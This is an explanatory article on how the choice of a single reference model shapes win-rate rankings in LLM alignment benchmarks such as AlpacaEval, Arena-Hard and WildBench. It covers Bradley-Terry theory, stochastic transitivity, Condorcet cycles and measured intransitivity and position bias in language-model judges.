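# How the choice of reference model changes conclusions from win-rate alignment evaluations

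## How does a win rate against one reference model become a ranking?

A language model is first trained to predict text. Its developers then train it to follow instructions and give the kind of answer people want, which they call alignment. Alignment usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good example answers. The resulting model is the starting point for further training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a separate reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly on the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the pairs without a reward model, making the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) also trains on pairs, but it aims for a fixed gap between the two answers instead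 of an ever wider one, to guard against overfitting. Nash-based training uses a model that predicts which of two answers people would choose, and searches for a language model that no other model beats more than half the time.

Most of what people ask a chatbot has no single correct answer, so evaluators compare the models that different methods produce by showing a judge two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. The judge can be a person, but is now more often another language model, mainly because of the price. For the AlpacaEval benchmark, a thousand comparisons cost $300 from human annotators and $13.60 from GPT-4. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the annotators on 69.2% of the pairs. The human standard is itself fairly loose, since a single annotator agreed with the majority of the others on only 65.7% of the pairs.

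### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluator uses a fixed set of N prompts and one fixed reference model, whose answers to those prompts are already saved. The tested model answers the same prompts, and a judge gives a verdict on each pair of answers. In Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, then picks one of five labels, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better".

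Judges tend to favour the answer in a particular position, first or second, regardless of its quality. Arena-Hard therefore has each pair judged twice, with the order swapped. AlpacaEval has each pair judged once, in random order, so that the bias should average out over the whole set of prompts. To combine two verdicts, *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) codes the five labels from −2 to 2 and averages them across the two orders. A positive average is a win, a negative one a loss, and zero a tie, so a tie in one order and a slight preference for the model in the other count as a win.

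The win rate is the average over prompts. Write v = 1 for a win against the reference model R, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. Then the win rate of model A is

w(A, R) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N) / N

Suppose three models, A, B and C, each answer ten prompts, and the judge compares every answer with R's.

| Tested model | Wins against R | Ties | Losses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 2 | (6 + 1) / 10 = 70% |
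| B | 5 | 2 | 3 | (5 + 1) / 10 = 60% |
| C | 3 | 1 | 6 | (3 + ½) / 10 = 35% |

Sorting by the last column gives the ranking A, B, C. The reference model falls between B and C, since its win rate is 50% by definition.

Benchmarks differ in how they calculate win rates. AlpacaEval's current version replaces the verdict with the probability that the judge prefers the tested model, so v can be any number between 0 and 1. Arena-Hard counts a strong preference as three wins, then fits a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a single score. It then converts these scores back into win rates against the reference.

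A small change in a model's average can move it several places in the ranking. Yorke held the prompts and the answers of two models fixed (GPT-4.1 mini as the tested model, o3-mini as the reference) and ran the same judge with the same instructions three times. The average moved by only about one point between runs, although the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts, because changes in the two directions mostly cancelled. When Yorke placed GPT-4.1 mini among 27 other models with published Arena-Hard judgments, the three runs ranked it 11th, 7th and 11th, since several neighbours were within about two points of each other. Some movement in a ranking is therefore noise that occurs even when the reference model stays the same.

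### Why evaluators use a single reference

The alternative is a round robin, which compares every model with every other. For M models and N prompts, a round robin needs N × M(M−1)/2 judgments, while comparing each model with one reference needs about N × M. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) did both for 22 models on 750 prompts, with 16,500 judgments against one reference and 173,250 for all pairs. With 44 models, those numbers would rise to 33,000 and 709,500. Judging each pair in both orders doubles all of these counts.

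A fixed reference saves a leaderboard the most work when a new model arrives. In a round robin of M models, the new model must be compared with M−1 others, whereas with a fixed reference it is compared with only one (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*). Nobody has to rerun the old models, and a laboratory can test each night's version of a model at little cost. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of Arena-Hard at $20 per model. A familiar reference also makes the score easy to interpret, because people who have never looked at the prompts can understand a score above 50% against a model they know.

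### AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, drawn from the test sets of five earlier projects. GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the reference model; an older version of the benchmark used text-davinci-003 as the reference. Language-model judges tend to prefer longer answers, so the default score is now the "length-controlled" win rate that *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced, which adjusts for differences in length. AlpacaEval's developers advise against using it for high-stakes decisions such as whether to release a model, and warn that a GPT-4 judge may favour models fine-tuned on GPT-4's output.

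The benchmark is still used. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) used it to measure the effect of a new training method, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated their 2026 experiments on its instructions. The evaluation toolkit EvalScope also offers it, again with GPT-4 Turbo's answers as the default reference.

Arena-Hard is the most visible of the three in 2026. Li and colleagues built its first version from 200,000 user queries. They grouped these into about 4,000 topics, had GPT-4 Turbo score each query on seven qualities such as specificity and complexity, and took two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics. The reference model was GPT-4-0314, and each tested model needed 1,000 judgments, two for each of the 500 prompts so that both answer orders were covered, according to Arena, the organisation that hosts the project.

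Version 2.0 has 500 hard prompts, which Yorke counts as 253 on coding and 247 on mathematics, and 250 creative writing prompts. Yorke lists Gemini 2.5 as the official judge and GPT-4.1 as an alternative. The reference for the hard prompts is OpenAI's o3-mini. The reference for creative writing is evidently Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, because *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports its score there as exactly 50.0 with an error margin of zero. Only the reference itself gets such a score, and o3-mini has the same one on the hard prompts.

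Some papers change these settings. *SPARD* (2026), a paper on a training method, reports results on the creative-writing prompts with GPT-4o as the judge and OpenAI's o1 as the reference. Two papers can therefore report "Arena-Hard v2.0" win rates against different reference models.

WildBench, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), compares each tested model with three references: GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B Chat. Its developers chose references "at varying performance levels", according to the *WildBench* paper, to make the comparison more comprehensive. They selected the benchmark's 1,024 tasks from more than a million logged conversations between people and chatbots. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge, and it uses a checklist of five to ten questions specific to each task. A model earns 100 points for an answer much better than the reference's, 50 for a slightly better one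 and none for a tie, and it loses 50 for a slightly worse answer and 100 for a much worse one. The final score is the average over tasks and references. Using three references requires three times as many judgments per model as using one.

WildBench's standing in 2026 is less clear. Yorke still cites it among the major open evaluation pipelines that rely on language-model judges, but the project's page lists Gemini 1.5 and Qwen2, both released in 2024, as waiting to be tested.

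### The human yardstick and Kendall's tau

All three projects justify their rankings by their agreement with Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models by human votes. Visitors ask a question and vote for the better of two models' answers before seeing the models' names. The site, later renamed LMArena and called Arena since January 2026, reports more than 82 million votes across its text, image and video leaderboards. It turns the votes into ratings with a Bradley-Terry model. Because the votes compare many different pairs of models, the rating scale doesn't depend on any single opponent. The ratings have their own bias, since voters respond to length and formatting as well as substance, so Arena also offers a ranking that controls for style.

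Agreement between a benchmark and the human ranking needs a measure, and the most useful one here is Kendall's tau. It looks at every pair of models and asks whether the two rankings put the pair in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose human voters rank four models A, B, C, D, and a benchmark ranks them B, A, C, D. The rankings agree on five of the six possible pairs and disagree only on A and B, so tau = (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67. If the benchmark also swapped C and D, tau would fall to (4 − 2) / 6 ≈ 0.33. Tau ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

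Tau is usually lower than the Spearman correlations that benchmarks tend to report. AlpacaEval's developers report a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena. On a set of 20 models in 2024, Li and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.92 for length-controlled AlpacaEval but a tau of 0.78. For Arena-Hard, the figures were 0.93 and 0.80. Twenty models make 190 pairs, and a tau of 0.80 means that about 19 of them are in the opposite order from the human ranking. A benchmark seldom ranks a very bad model above a very good one, so the reversed pairs are mostly models of similar quality, which are the ones readers want to compare.

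### From the reference to the rivals

A win rate of 70% compares A only with the reference model. Readers rarely care about the reference; they want to know whether A is better than B, or whether DPO produced a better model than RLHF from the same starting model. They take the gap between A's 70% and B's 60% as the answer, although the judge never saw an answer from A next to one from B. Alignment research relies heavily on this inference, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues count the paper that introduced DPO among the many that compare models through a single reference.

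In the ten-prompt example, A can have a higher win rate than B against R and still lose to B head to head. Suppose A and B both beat R on prompts 1 to 5, both tie with it on prompt 7 and both lose to it on prompts 9 and 10. A's lead then comes entirely from prompt 6, where A wins and B ties, and prompt 8, where A ties and B loses. If the judge compares A and B directly, A wins prompts 6 and 8, as expected. But B may well have the better answer on each of the five prompts where both beat R and the two where both lost to it. In that case, with a tie on prompt 7, B's head-to-head win rate against A is 75%.

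The judge's preferences are consistent on every prompt. R's answers were too poor on five prompts, and too good on two, to separate the models. If R were replaced with a reference model whose answers fell between A's and B's in quality on every prompt where the two differ, and tied with both on prompt 7, B would score 75% and A would score 25%.

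## When would every reference model give the same ranking?

The reversal in the ten-prompt example could not happen if each language model had a single level of quality that decided all its win rates. The Bradley-Terry model turns that idea into a formula, in which the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores, s(A) and s(B):

w(A, B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

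The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a win rate of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73.1%, a lead of 2 gives 88.1% and a lead of 4 gives 98.2%. The win rate depends only on the difference between two models' scores, so adding the same number to every model's score doesn't change any win rate.

### Why the order survives under Bradley-Terry

Suppose A has a higher score than B, and take any reference model R. Subtracting R's score from both sides of s(A) > s(B) gives

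s(A) − s(R) > s(B) − s(R)

Since σ is strictly increasing, applying it to both sides preserves the inequality, so w(A, R) > w(B, R). The argument doesn't depend on the value of s(R), so it holds whether the reference loses to both models, beats both, or falls between them. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that the same property holds if any other strictly increasing function replaces σ.

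The spacing does change. Here are three models with scores of 2, 1 and 0, each compared with three different references:

| Score of the reference | Model with score 2 | Model with score 1 | Model with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 99.3% | 98.2% | 95.3% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 50.0% | 26.9% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The order is the same in every row, but the gap between the first two models is 1.1 points in the top row, 23.1 in the middle row and 2.9 in the bottom row. The size of a win-rate gap therefore depends on the reference model, even when Bradley-Terry holds perfectly.

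Under Bradley-Terry, the ratio of two models' odds of beating a reference doesn't depend on the reference. The odds that A beats R are e^(s(A) − s(R)), so dividing A's odds by B's cancels R's score and leaves the odds that A beats B. In the ten-prompt example, A's 70% against R means odds of 7 to 3, and B's 60% means 3 to 2. Dividing gives 14 to 9, so A should beat B about 61% of the time. A won only 25% in that example, so no set of Bradley-Terry scores could fit all three win rates. Xu and colleagues use the same calculation to measure soft intransitivity on a single prompt. They predict each of three win rates from the other two and record how far the prediction is from the judge's actual preference.

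### The general condition

Bradley-Terry is more than an evaluator needs if only the order matters. What the evaluator needs is that, for any two models A and B and any two references R and R′,

w(A, R) ≥ w(B, R) exactly when w(A, R′) ≥ w(B, R′)

Psychologists and economists studied this condition decades before language models existed. In their work, A and B are things a person might choose, and w is how often the person chooses one over the other. Ryan (2016), in *Representation of Binary Choice Probabilities. Part I*, calls the condition independence and proves Tversky and Russo's 1969 theorem that it is equivalent to each of three other conditions.

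Independence from the choice of reference model implies substitutability, which means that A wins at least half its comparisons with B exactly when A does at least as well as B against any third model. To derive this, let B be the reference. B's win rate against itself is 50% by definition, so A does at least as well as B against this reference exactly when A wins at least half its comparisons with B. By independence, that order is the same under every other reference. A leaderboard ranking that is the same under every reference must therefore also be the head-to-head ranking.

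Another equivalent condition, simple scalability, is a looser version of Bradley-Terry. Each model still has one score, but the win rate can be any function of the two models' scores that strictly increases with the model's own score and strictly decreases with its opponent's. It need not be a function of their difference.

The last is a stronger form of transitivity. Suppose A wins at least 50% against B, and B wins at least 50% against C. Then A's win rate against C must be at least as high as the larger of those two, and strictly higher if both are above 50%. Ryan calls this strict stochastic transitivity. Tversky and Russo called it "strong stochastic transitivity", but most authors now use that name for the rule without the "strictly higher" requirement.

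*Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) uses the now usual definition of strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that the competitors can be ordered so that a higher one does at least as well as a lower one against any opponent. This rules out reversals but allows ties that depend on the reference. In an example that Ryan adapts from earlier work, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each two-thirds of the time. Against A, B and C both win 33.3%. Against C, B wins 66.7%, while C's win rate against itself is 50%. An evaluator using A as the reference would miss a difference between B and C that is plain with C as the reference.

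Strong stochastic transitivity is close to the weakest condition that rules out reversals. If A beats B more than half the time, then A ranks above B when B is the reference. For no other reference to reverse that order, A must do at least as well as B against all of them, which is what strong stochastic transitivity requires. Strong stochastic transitivity and the absence of reversals differ only for pairs that tie at exactly 50%. In results reported by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo won 50% against GPT-4o, but with Claude 3 Opus as the reference, GPT-4 Turbo won 72% and GPT-4o won 68%.

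A stable order doesn't imply that Bradley-Terry holds. Shah and colleagues show this with a buyer comparing four cars. The buyer always picks the more economical car if it goes at least 10 kilometres further per litre, and otherwise chooses mostly by comfort. Cars 1 to 4 go 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, and they rank in the same order for comfort. Car 1 beats car 2 in 75% of comparisons, car 3 beats car 4 in 62.5%, car 1 beats car 3 in 87.5%, and car 2 always beats car 4.

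If win rates depended only on differences in score, car 1's lead over car 2 would be larger than car 3's lead over car 4. Adding the gap between cars 2 and 3 to both leads would then make car 1's lead over car 3 larger than car 2's lead over car 4. But car 1 beats car 3 87.5% of the time, while car 2 beats car 4 100% of the time. No model that gives each car a single score and uses only score differences fits these win rates, even though the order of the cars never reverses. Shah and colleagues cite several experiments on human choices in which such models fitted poorly but strong stochastic transitivity usually held.

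### Why the absence of cycles is not enough

Discussions of fixed references usually state a weaker assumption. As Don-Yehiya and colleagues put it, if A loses to the reference and the reference loses to B, then A loses to B. This is transitivity, and it helps only when the reference falls between the two models. If A and B both beat the reference, transitivity doesn't determine which is better, so it can't order any pair when the reference is weaker than every tested model.

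Ruling out cycles only restricts which win rates are above 50%, but a ranking against one reference also depends on how far above or below 50% those win rates are. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) sets out three levels of the transitivity requirement, and Ryan's strict version is a fourth. In each case, suppose A wins at least 50% against B, and B wins at least 50% against C.

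| Level | Requirement for A against C | Possible effect of a new reference on the order |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | At least 50% | Reversal |
| Moderate | At least the smaller of the other two win rates | Reversal |
| Strong | At least the larger of the other two | A tie appears or disappears |
| Strict | As strong, and above the larger if both exceed 50% | None |

Changing the reference can reverse a ranking without any cycle, even if Bradley-Terry holds on every prompt. Suppose half of a benchmark's prompts are about coding and half ask for creative writing. Model A is a generalist that scores 1 on both. Model B is a specialist that scores 3 on coding and −0.5 on writing. On both kinds of prompt, the weak reference scores −3 and the strong reference scores 3.

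| Reference | A, coding | A, writing | A, all prompts | B, coding | B, writing | B, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (−3) | 98.2% | 98.2% | **98.2%** | 99.8% | 92.4% | **96.1%** |
| Strong (3) | 11.9% | 11.9% | **11.9%** | 50.0% | 2.9% | **26.5%** |

A ranks first against the weak reference, and B ranks first against the strong one. Head to head, A wins 11.9% of the coding prompts and 81.8% of the writing prompts, or 46.8% overall, so B is slightly ahead. The four models can still be ranked in the order strong reference, B, A, weak reference, with each beating every model below it, so there is no cycle. The moderate condition also holds, but the strong condition fails. B beats A, and A beats the weak reference 98.2% of the time, so the strong condition requires B to beat the weak reference at least that often, but B does so only 96.1% of the time.

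Averaging over prompts causes the reversal. Against both references, B is ahead of A on coding prompts and behind on writing prompts. The reference changes how much each type of prompt contributes to the total. Against the weak reference, both models win almost every coding prompt, so B's large advantage in coding gains it only 1.6 points on A, while its weakness in writing loses it 5.8. Against the strong reference, B gains 38.1 points from coding and loses only 9.0 from writing, because A also loses most of the writing prompts. As the reference's score rises from −3 to 3, B overtakes A at about 0.74.

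Two references of equal overall strength can still rank A and B differently if they are good at different things. For example, a reference that scores 3 on coding and −3 on writing ties head to head with one that has those scores swapped. A wins 55.1% of the time against either of them. B wins 71.2% against the coding specialist and 51.3% against the writing specialist, so B ranks above A with the first reference and below A with the second.

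If Bradley-Terry holds on each prompt and A's score is at least as high as B's on all of them, then A's win rate against any reference is at least as high as B's on every prompt, and therefore on average. So when Bradley-Terry holds on each prompt, changing the reference can reverse the ranking only if each model scores higher than the other on some prompts.

Real models do differ in this way. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) assume, as the example does, that Bradley-Terry holds on each prompt with scores that vary between prompts. They note that the win rate averaged over prompts "no longer follows a simple logistic model". To estimate the scores, they trained a language model on up to 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes to read a prompt and output a score for each of 130 models. On 41,507 further votes, replacing the average leaderboard with prompt-specific scores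 reduced the prediction error several times as much as replacing a coin flip with the average leaderboard.

Rankings by category can differ greatly from the overall ranking. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) covers a dataset in which none of the eight Claude models ranks in the overall top 20, but three rank in the top five for one category of prompts. Neither work tests whether changing the reference reverses the order of a pair, but both cast doubt on the idea that the better model in a pair is usually better on every prompt.

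### How three consistent raters produce a cycle

Averaging over people can do more damage, since it can create a cycle out of preferences that contain none. The standard example goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*. Three raters each have a perfectly consistent order of three models:

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
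|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each of these preferences has a two-thirds majority, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Now suppose an evaluator picks one of the three as the reference:

| Reference | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
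| A | 50% | 33.3% | 66.7% | C, A, B |
| B | 66.7% | 50% | 33.3% | A, B, C |
| C | 33.3% | 66.7% | 50% | B, C, A |

Each model ranks second when it is the reference and first when one of the others is the reference. None of these rankings is more correct than the rest, because the raters as a group have no best model. In the coding and writing example, by contrast, B won the head-to-head comparison, so the ranking against the weak reference was wrong about that pair.

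Condorcet's cycle also matters for training, because it limits which preferences the reward model in RLHF can represent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if there are no exact ties, a set of scores can agree with every majority preference exactly when there is no cycle. These scores only need to put each pair of answers in the right order, so they can exist even when rankings against different single references disagree, as in the coding and writing example.

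In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, about 6% of all ways of dividing raters among the six possible rankings of three answers produced such a cycle. For larger numbers of answers, they assume that each rater draws a ranking at random, with some answers more likely to rank highly than others. The chance of at least one cycle then approaches certainty as the number of answers grows. Because this result requires only one cycle somewhere among the answers to one prompt, it implies little about averages over hundreds of prompts. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the average win rates of 20 models when they had each pair judged in both orders.

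A single judge can produce the same pattern as a group of raters if its ranking changes with the type of prompt. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober) describes a student who repeatedly offers an adviser a choice of two meeting places and records the answers. Over 30 offers of each pair, the adviser picks the alumni center over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times. The adviser always chooses the place closer to that day's classroom, which is in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays, so the choices are rational even though they form a cycle. If the three buildings were three types of prompt, a judge with a consistent order on each type would produce a cycle in the benchmark's averages.

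### Telling the sources of reference dependence apart

A ranking may therefore change with the reference for reasons other than judge error. The change has four possible sources, which need different checks.

**Cyclic judgments.** A judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A on the same prompt, as language-model judges sometimes do. Having the judge compare all three pairs of answers to that prompt tests for this directly. Average win rates can also reveal cyclic judgments. If every judgment follows a consistent order, at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" can be true at once, so the three win rates can add up to at most 200% across any mixture of prompts and raters. Condorcet's example reaches that limit. If the total is higher, some of the individual judgments must be cyclic.

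This test can find cyclic judgments even when the averages contain no cycle. In the same story by Regenwetter and colleagues, a second adviser picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. C beats A the other 30% of the time, which brings the total to 210%. The second adviser therefore cannot have had a consistent order every time, even though these choices look more orderly than the first adviser's. Passing the test proves much less, because cyclic judgments in opposite directions can cancel out.

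Regenwetter and colleagues applied this limit to data from many studies that had looked for intransitive choices in people and animals. Violations were about as rare as chance alone would produce. They concluded that earlier researchers had mistaken preferences that vary from one occasion to the next for cyclic ones. This result doesn't rule out cyclic preferences in language-model judges.

**Differences between prompts** can change the ranking even when every judgment is consistent, as in the coding and writing example. To check for this, an evaluator can rank the models separately on each type of prompt under several references. If those rankings agree across references and only the ranking on all prompts changes, the change comes from averaging over prompt types. A better judge wouldn't help, because the judge made no mistakes. The evaluator has to decide how much weight to give coding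 and writing, since otherwise the choice of reference sets those weights by accident.

**Differences between raters** can make the ranking depend on the reference model in the same way as differences between prompts, because the arithmetic is the same. They can also be checked in the same way, by ranking the models separately for each rater or group of raters. A benchmark with one language model as its judge has only one rater, but two benchmarks may still disagree because their judges differ. In Chatbot Arena, it is hard to separate the effect of raters from that of prompts because visitors vote on questions they wrote themselves. Someone who mostly asks about code may also have different tastes from other voters.

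With a limited number of verdicts, sampling error can produce reversals and cycles even if the true win rates satisfy Bradley-Terry exactly. Suppose three models are equally good and a judge gives one independent verdict on each pair. Two of the eight equally likely outcomes are cycles, so a cycle appears a quarter of the time. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) extends this to many competitors under Bradley-Terry, with one comparison per pair. The expected number of cyclic triples grows in proportion to the number of competitors, and nearly all of them involve close neighbours in the ranking.

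Sampling error also affects averages over a whole benchmark. With 750 prompts and no ties, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a one-point lead can easily reverse by chance when the evaluator collects new verdicts against another reference. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports a similar problem in about 140,000 human votes from Arena. Rankings differ between prompt categories, but many apparent differences between models are too small to be statistically meaningful.

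More prompts of the same kinds reduce sampling error, but they don't remove the other three sources. The win rates in the coding and writing example are exact probabilities, so the reversal would remain however many prompts the evaluator added.

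## Do judges have intransitive preferences?

Language-model judges do produce cycles on single prompts, mostly when the three answers are close in quality. These cycles largely cancel out when results are averaged over a whole benchmark, but a milder inconsistency remains. The most detailed measurements come from Xu and colleagues, who studied 20 models on both the AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena leaderboards. GPT-4 Turbo compared every pair of these models on AlpacaEval's prompts, and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo repeated some of the comparisons.

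### Two measures of intransitivity

The judge names the better answer with a single token, and Xu and colleagues measured the strength of its preference by the probability it gave each name. They ran every comparison four times, twice in each answer order, and averaged the results. If the average fell between 47.5% and 52.5%, they counted a tie.

Their first measure is the share of prompts on which the verdicts for three models don't fit any ranking. Each of the three pairs can end in a win, a tie or a loss, so there are 27 combinations, of which 14 are intransitive. Only 2 of the 14 are cycles, and the other 12 involve ties, for example when A beats B and B beats C but A ties with C.

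The second measure also captures soft intransitivity, using the Bradley-Terry prediction described earlier. If p(A, B) is the judge's preference for A over B on one prompt and d(A, B) = ln(p(A, B) / (1 − p(A, B))) is its log-odds, the prediction is

p̂(A, B) = σ(d(A, C) − d(B, C))

The soft deviation score compares p with p̂ for each of the three pairs and averages the results. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. If the judge prefers A to B with 90% probability, B to C with 90% and A to C with 60%, there is no cycle. But the first two probabilities imply 98.8% for A over C, so the score is above zero.

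A high soft deviation score on a single prompt doesn't always mean that the judge's order is unstable. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each with 99% probability, has a consistent order. But the last two preferences predict only a 50% probability of preferring A to B, so the judge still gets a high score.

### Close models produce more intransitivity

Xu and colleagues chose four triples of models with different gaps between their AlpacaEval win rates, which are shown in brackets below. The "cycles" columns give results without the tie band, where nearly all remaining violations are cycles.

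| Models compared | GPT-4 Turbo, all violations | GPT-4 Turbo, cycles | GPT-3.5 Turbo, all violations | GPT-3.5 Turbo, cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (51.3%), Qwen1.5 72B (26.5%), Mistral 7B (14.7%) | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| GPT-4o (51.3%), Qwen1.5 72B (26.5%), Claude 3 Sonnet (25.6%) | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Yi 34B (29.7%), Qwen1.5 72B (26.5%), Mistral 7B (14.7%) | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
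| Qwen1.5 72B (26.5%), Claude 3 Sonnet (25.6%), GPT-4-0314 (22.1%) | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, intransitivity was most common in the last triple, where all three models are close. The soft deviation score followed the same pattern, rising from 0.112 in the first triple to 0.143 in the last. Across all triples of the 20 models, both measures peaked where the models' win rates were nearly equal.

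GPT-3.5 Turbo was intransitive on more than a fifth of the prompts in every triple, but almost all of those cases involved ties, where it had no clear preference between two responses. Without the tie band, its rate fell below 2%, about the same as GPT-4 Turbo's and far below the 25% that coin tosses would produce.

### Position bias is the main cause

Much of this indecision comes from position bias. If a judge picks whichever answer comes first, swapping the order reverses its verdict, and the average of the two orders is close to 50%. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, swapping the order flipped at least one of the three verdicts on over 96% of prompts.

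GPT-4 Turbo was more consistent, but in the closest triple all three of its verdicts stayed the same after the swap on only 217 of the 805 prompts. Its preferences were intransitive on one of those 217 prompts and on 67 of the other 588 (11.4%). This contrast probably overstates the effect of position bias, because when answers are close, a judge is more likely both to be affected by their order and to have intransitive preferences.

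Changing the procedure gives more direct evidence. Judging each pair in both orders, instead of one random order, cut GPT-4 Turbo's intransitivity by 17% to 44%, with the smallest reduction in the closest triple. It slightly increased GPT-3.5 Turbo's intransitivity because so many of that judge's averages over the two orders were ties.

Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias isn't the only cause of intransitivity, because some prompts remain intransitive even though swapping the order of the answers never changes the verdict. They suggest that when answers are similar, the judge applies different criteria to different pairs, which can produce a cycle as in rock-paper-scissors. The evidence is thin in the closest triple, where the standard instructions left only one such prompt.

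### Written reasoning and ties made it worse

Xu and colleagues tried to reduce intransitivity in the closest triple by changing the judge's instructions. One change, chain-of-thought prompting, had the judge write out its reasoning before its verdict. Another gave it a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each prompt, and a third let it declare a tie.

| Instructions to GPT-4 Turbo | Prompts with no flipped verdict | Intransitive prompts | Intransitive prompts without the tie band |
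|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 217 | 68 | 23 |
| Checklist | 227 | 64 | 23 |
| Chain of thought | 301 | 153 | 47 |
| Chain of thought, checklist | 268 | 177 | 52 |
| Chain of thought, ties allowed | 210 | 144 | 92 |
| Chain of thought, checklist, ties allowed | 181 | 193 | 139 |

Chain-of-thought prompting made fewer verdicts flip when the order of the answers was swapped, but it more than doubled the number of intransitive prompts. Xu and colleagues suspect that written reasoning leads the judge to use different criteria for different pairs. Ties may also contribute to the increase. After arguing for one answer, a judge usually assigns it a probability near 100%, so a verdict that flips averages to almost exactly 50% across the two orders and becomes a tie.

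Allowing ties increased intransitivity in three of the four available comparisons. The exception was chain of thought without a checklist and with the tie band, where the count fell slightly from 153 to 144. Without the band, the count rose from 47 to 92.

### No cycles between whole models

When Xu and colleagues balanced the answer orders, the average win rates contained no cycles among the 1,140 possible triples of 20 models. The soft deviation score of these averages was 0.0004, roughly 300 times lower than on single prompts.

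A cycle did appear when they kept only one of the four verdicts, chosen at random, for each pair and prompt. Qwen1.5 72B then beat Yi 34B, Yi 34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5 72B. Over 50 repetitions of this procedure, the soft deviation score averaged 0.00054, about a third higher than with all four verdicts. Using one verdict also makes the averages noisier, so position bias may not explain the whole increase.

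Only soft intransitivity therefore remained between whole models in the balanced data. This kind of intransitivity can still reorder a leaderboard, and many of the 20 models changed rank when Xu and colleagues changed the reference model.

### Measurements with newer judges

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) tested six judges newer than GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo: GPT-5.4 mini and nano, two Ministral 3 models and two Gemma 3 models. The judges compared 200 school texts by how easy they were to understand and 200 student essays by quality. Brocai and Becker ran each comparison in both orders and counted it as a tie if the verdict changed with the order.

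Cycles made up 0.0% of triples for every judge on both collections. This count is stricter than Xu and colleagues' because all three verdicts in a cycle must stay the same after the swap. In 3.6% to 29.3% of triples, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A and C did not tie. Brocai and Becker argue that this can be reasonable. A judge may miss each of two small differences in quality but still notice their sum.

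The texts in that experiment were written by people and probably varied more in quality than the answers of competing language models. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) used eight machine-written summaries of each of 30 news articles. The judges were GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Mistral Small 3.1. When they compared the summaries for coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples were cycles, but a third to a half of the articles had at least one. For fluency, that share reached two thirds with Llama as the judge.

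The figures for whole articles make cycles look more common than they are, because eight summaries form 56 triples and any of them can be a cycle. On coherence, Llama averaged less than one cycle for every two articles. On one article, 17 of Mistral Small's 56 triples were cycles, compared with an average of 14 if the verdicts were coin tosses. Each pair received three verdicts, which can't be split evenly between the two answer orders, so position bias may explain some of these cycles.

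Gupta and Kumar also tried to repair the rankings by reversing the fewest verdicts needed to remove all cycles. This raised Kendall's tau with the human ranking from 0.571 to 0.643 for Llama but lowered it from 0.714 to 0.643 for GPT-4o mini. Removing the cycles did not reliably help, apparently because they were too rare and scattered.

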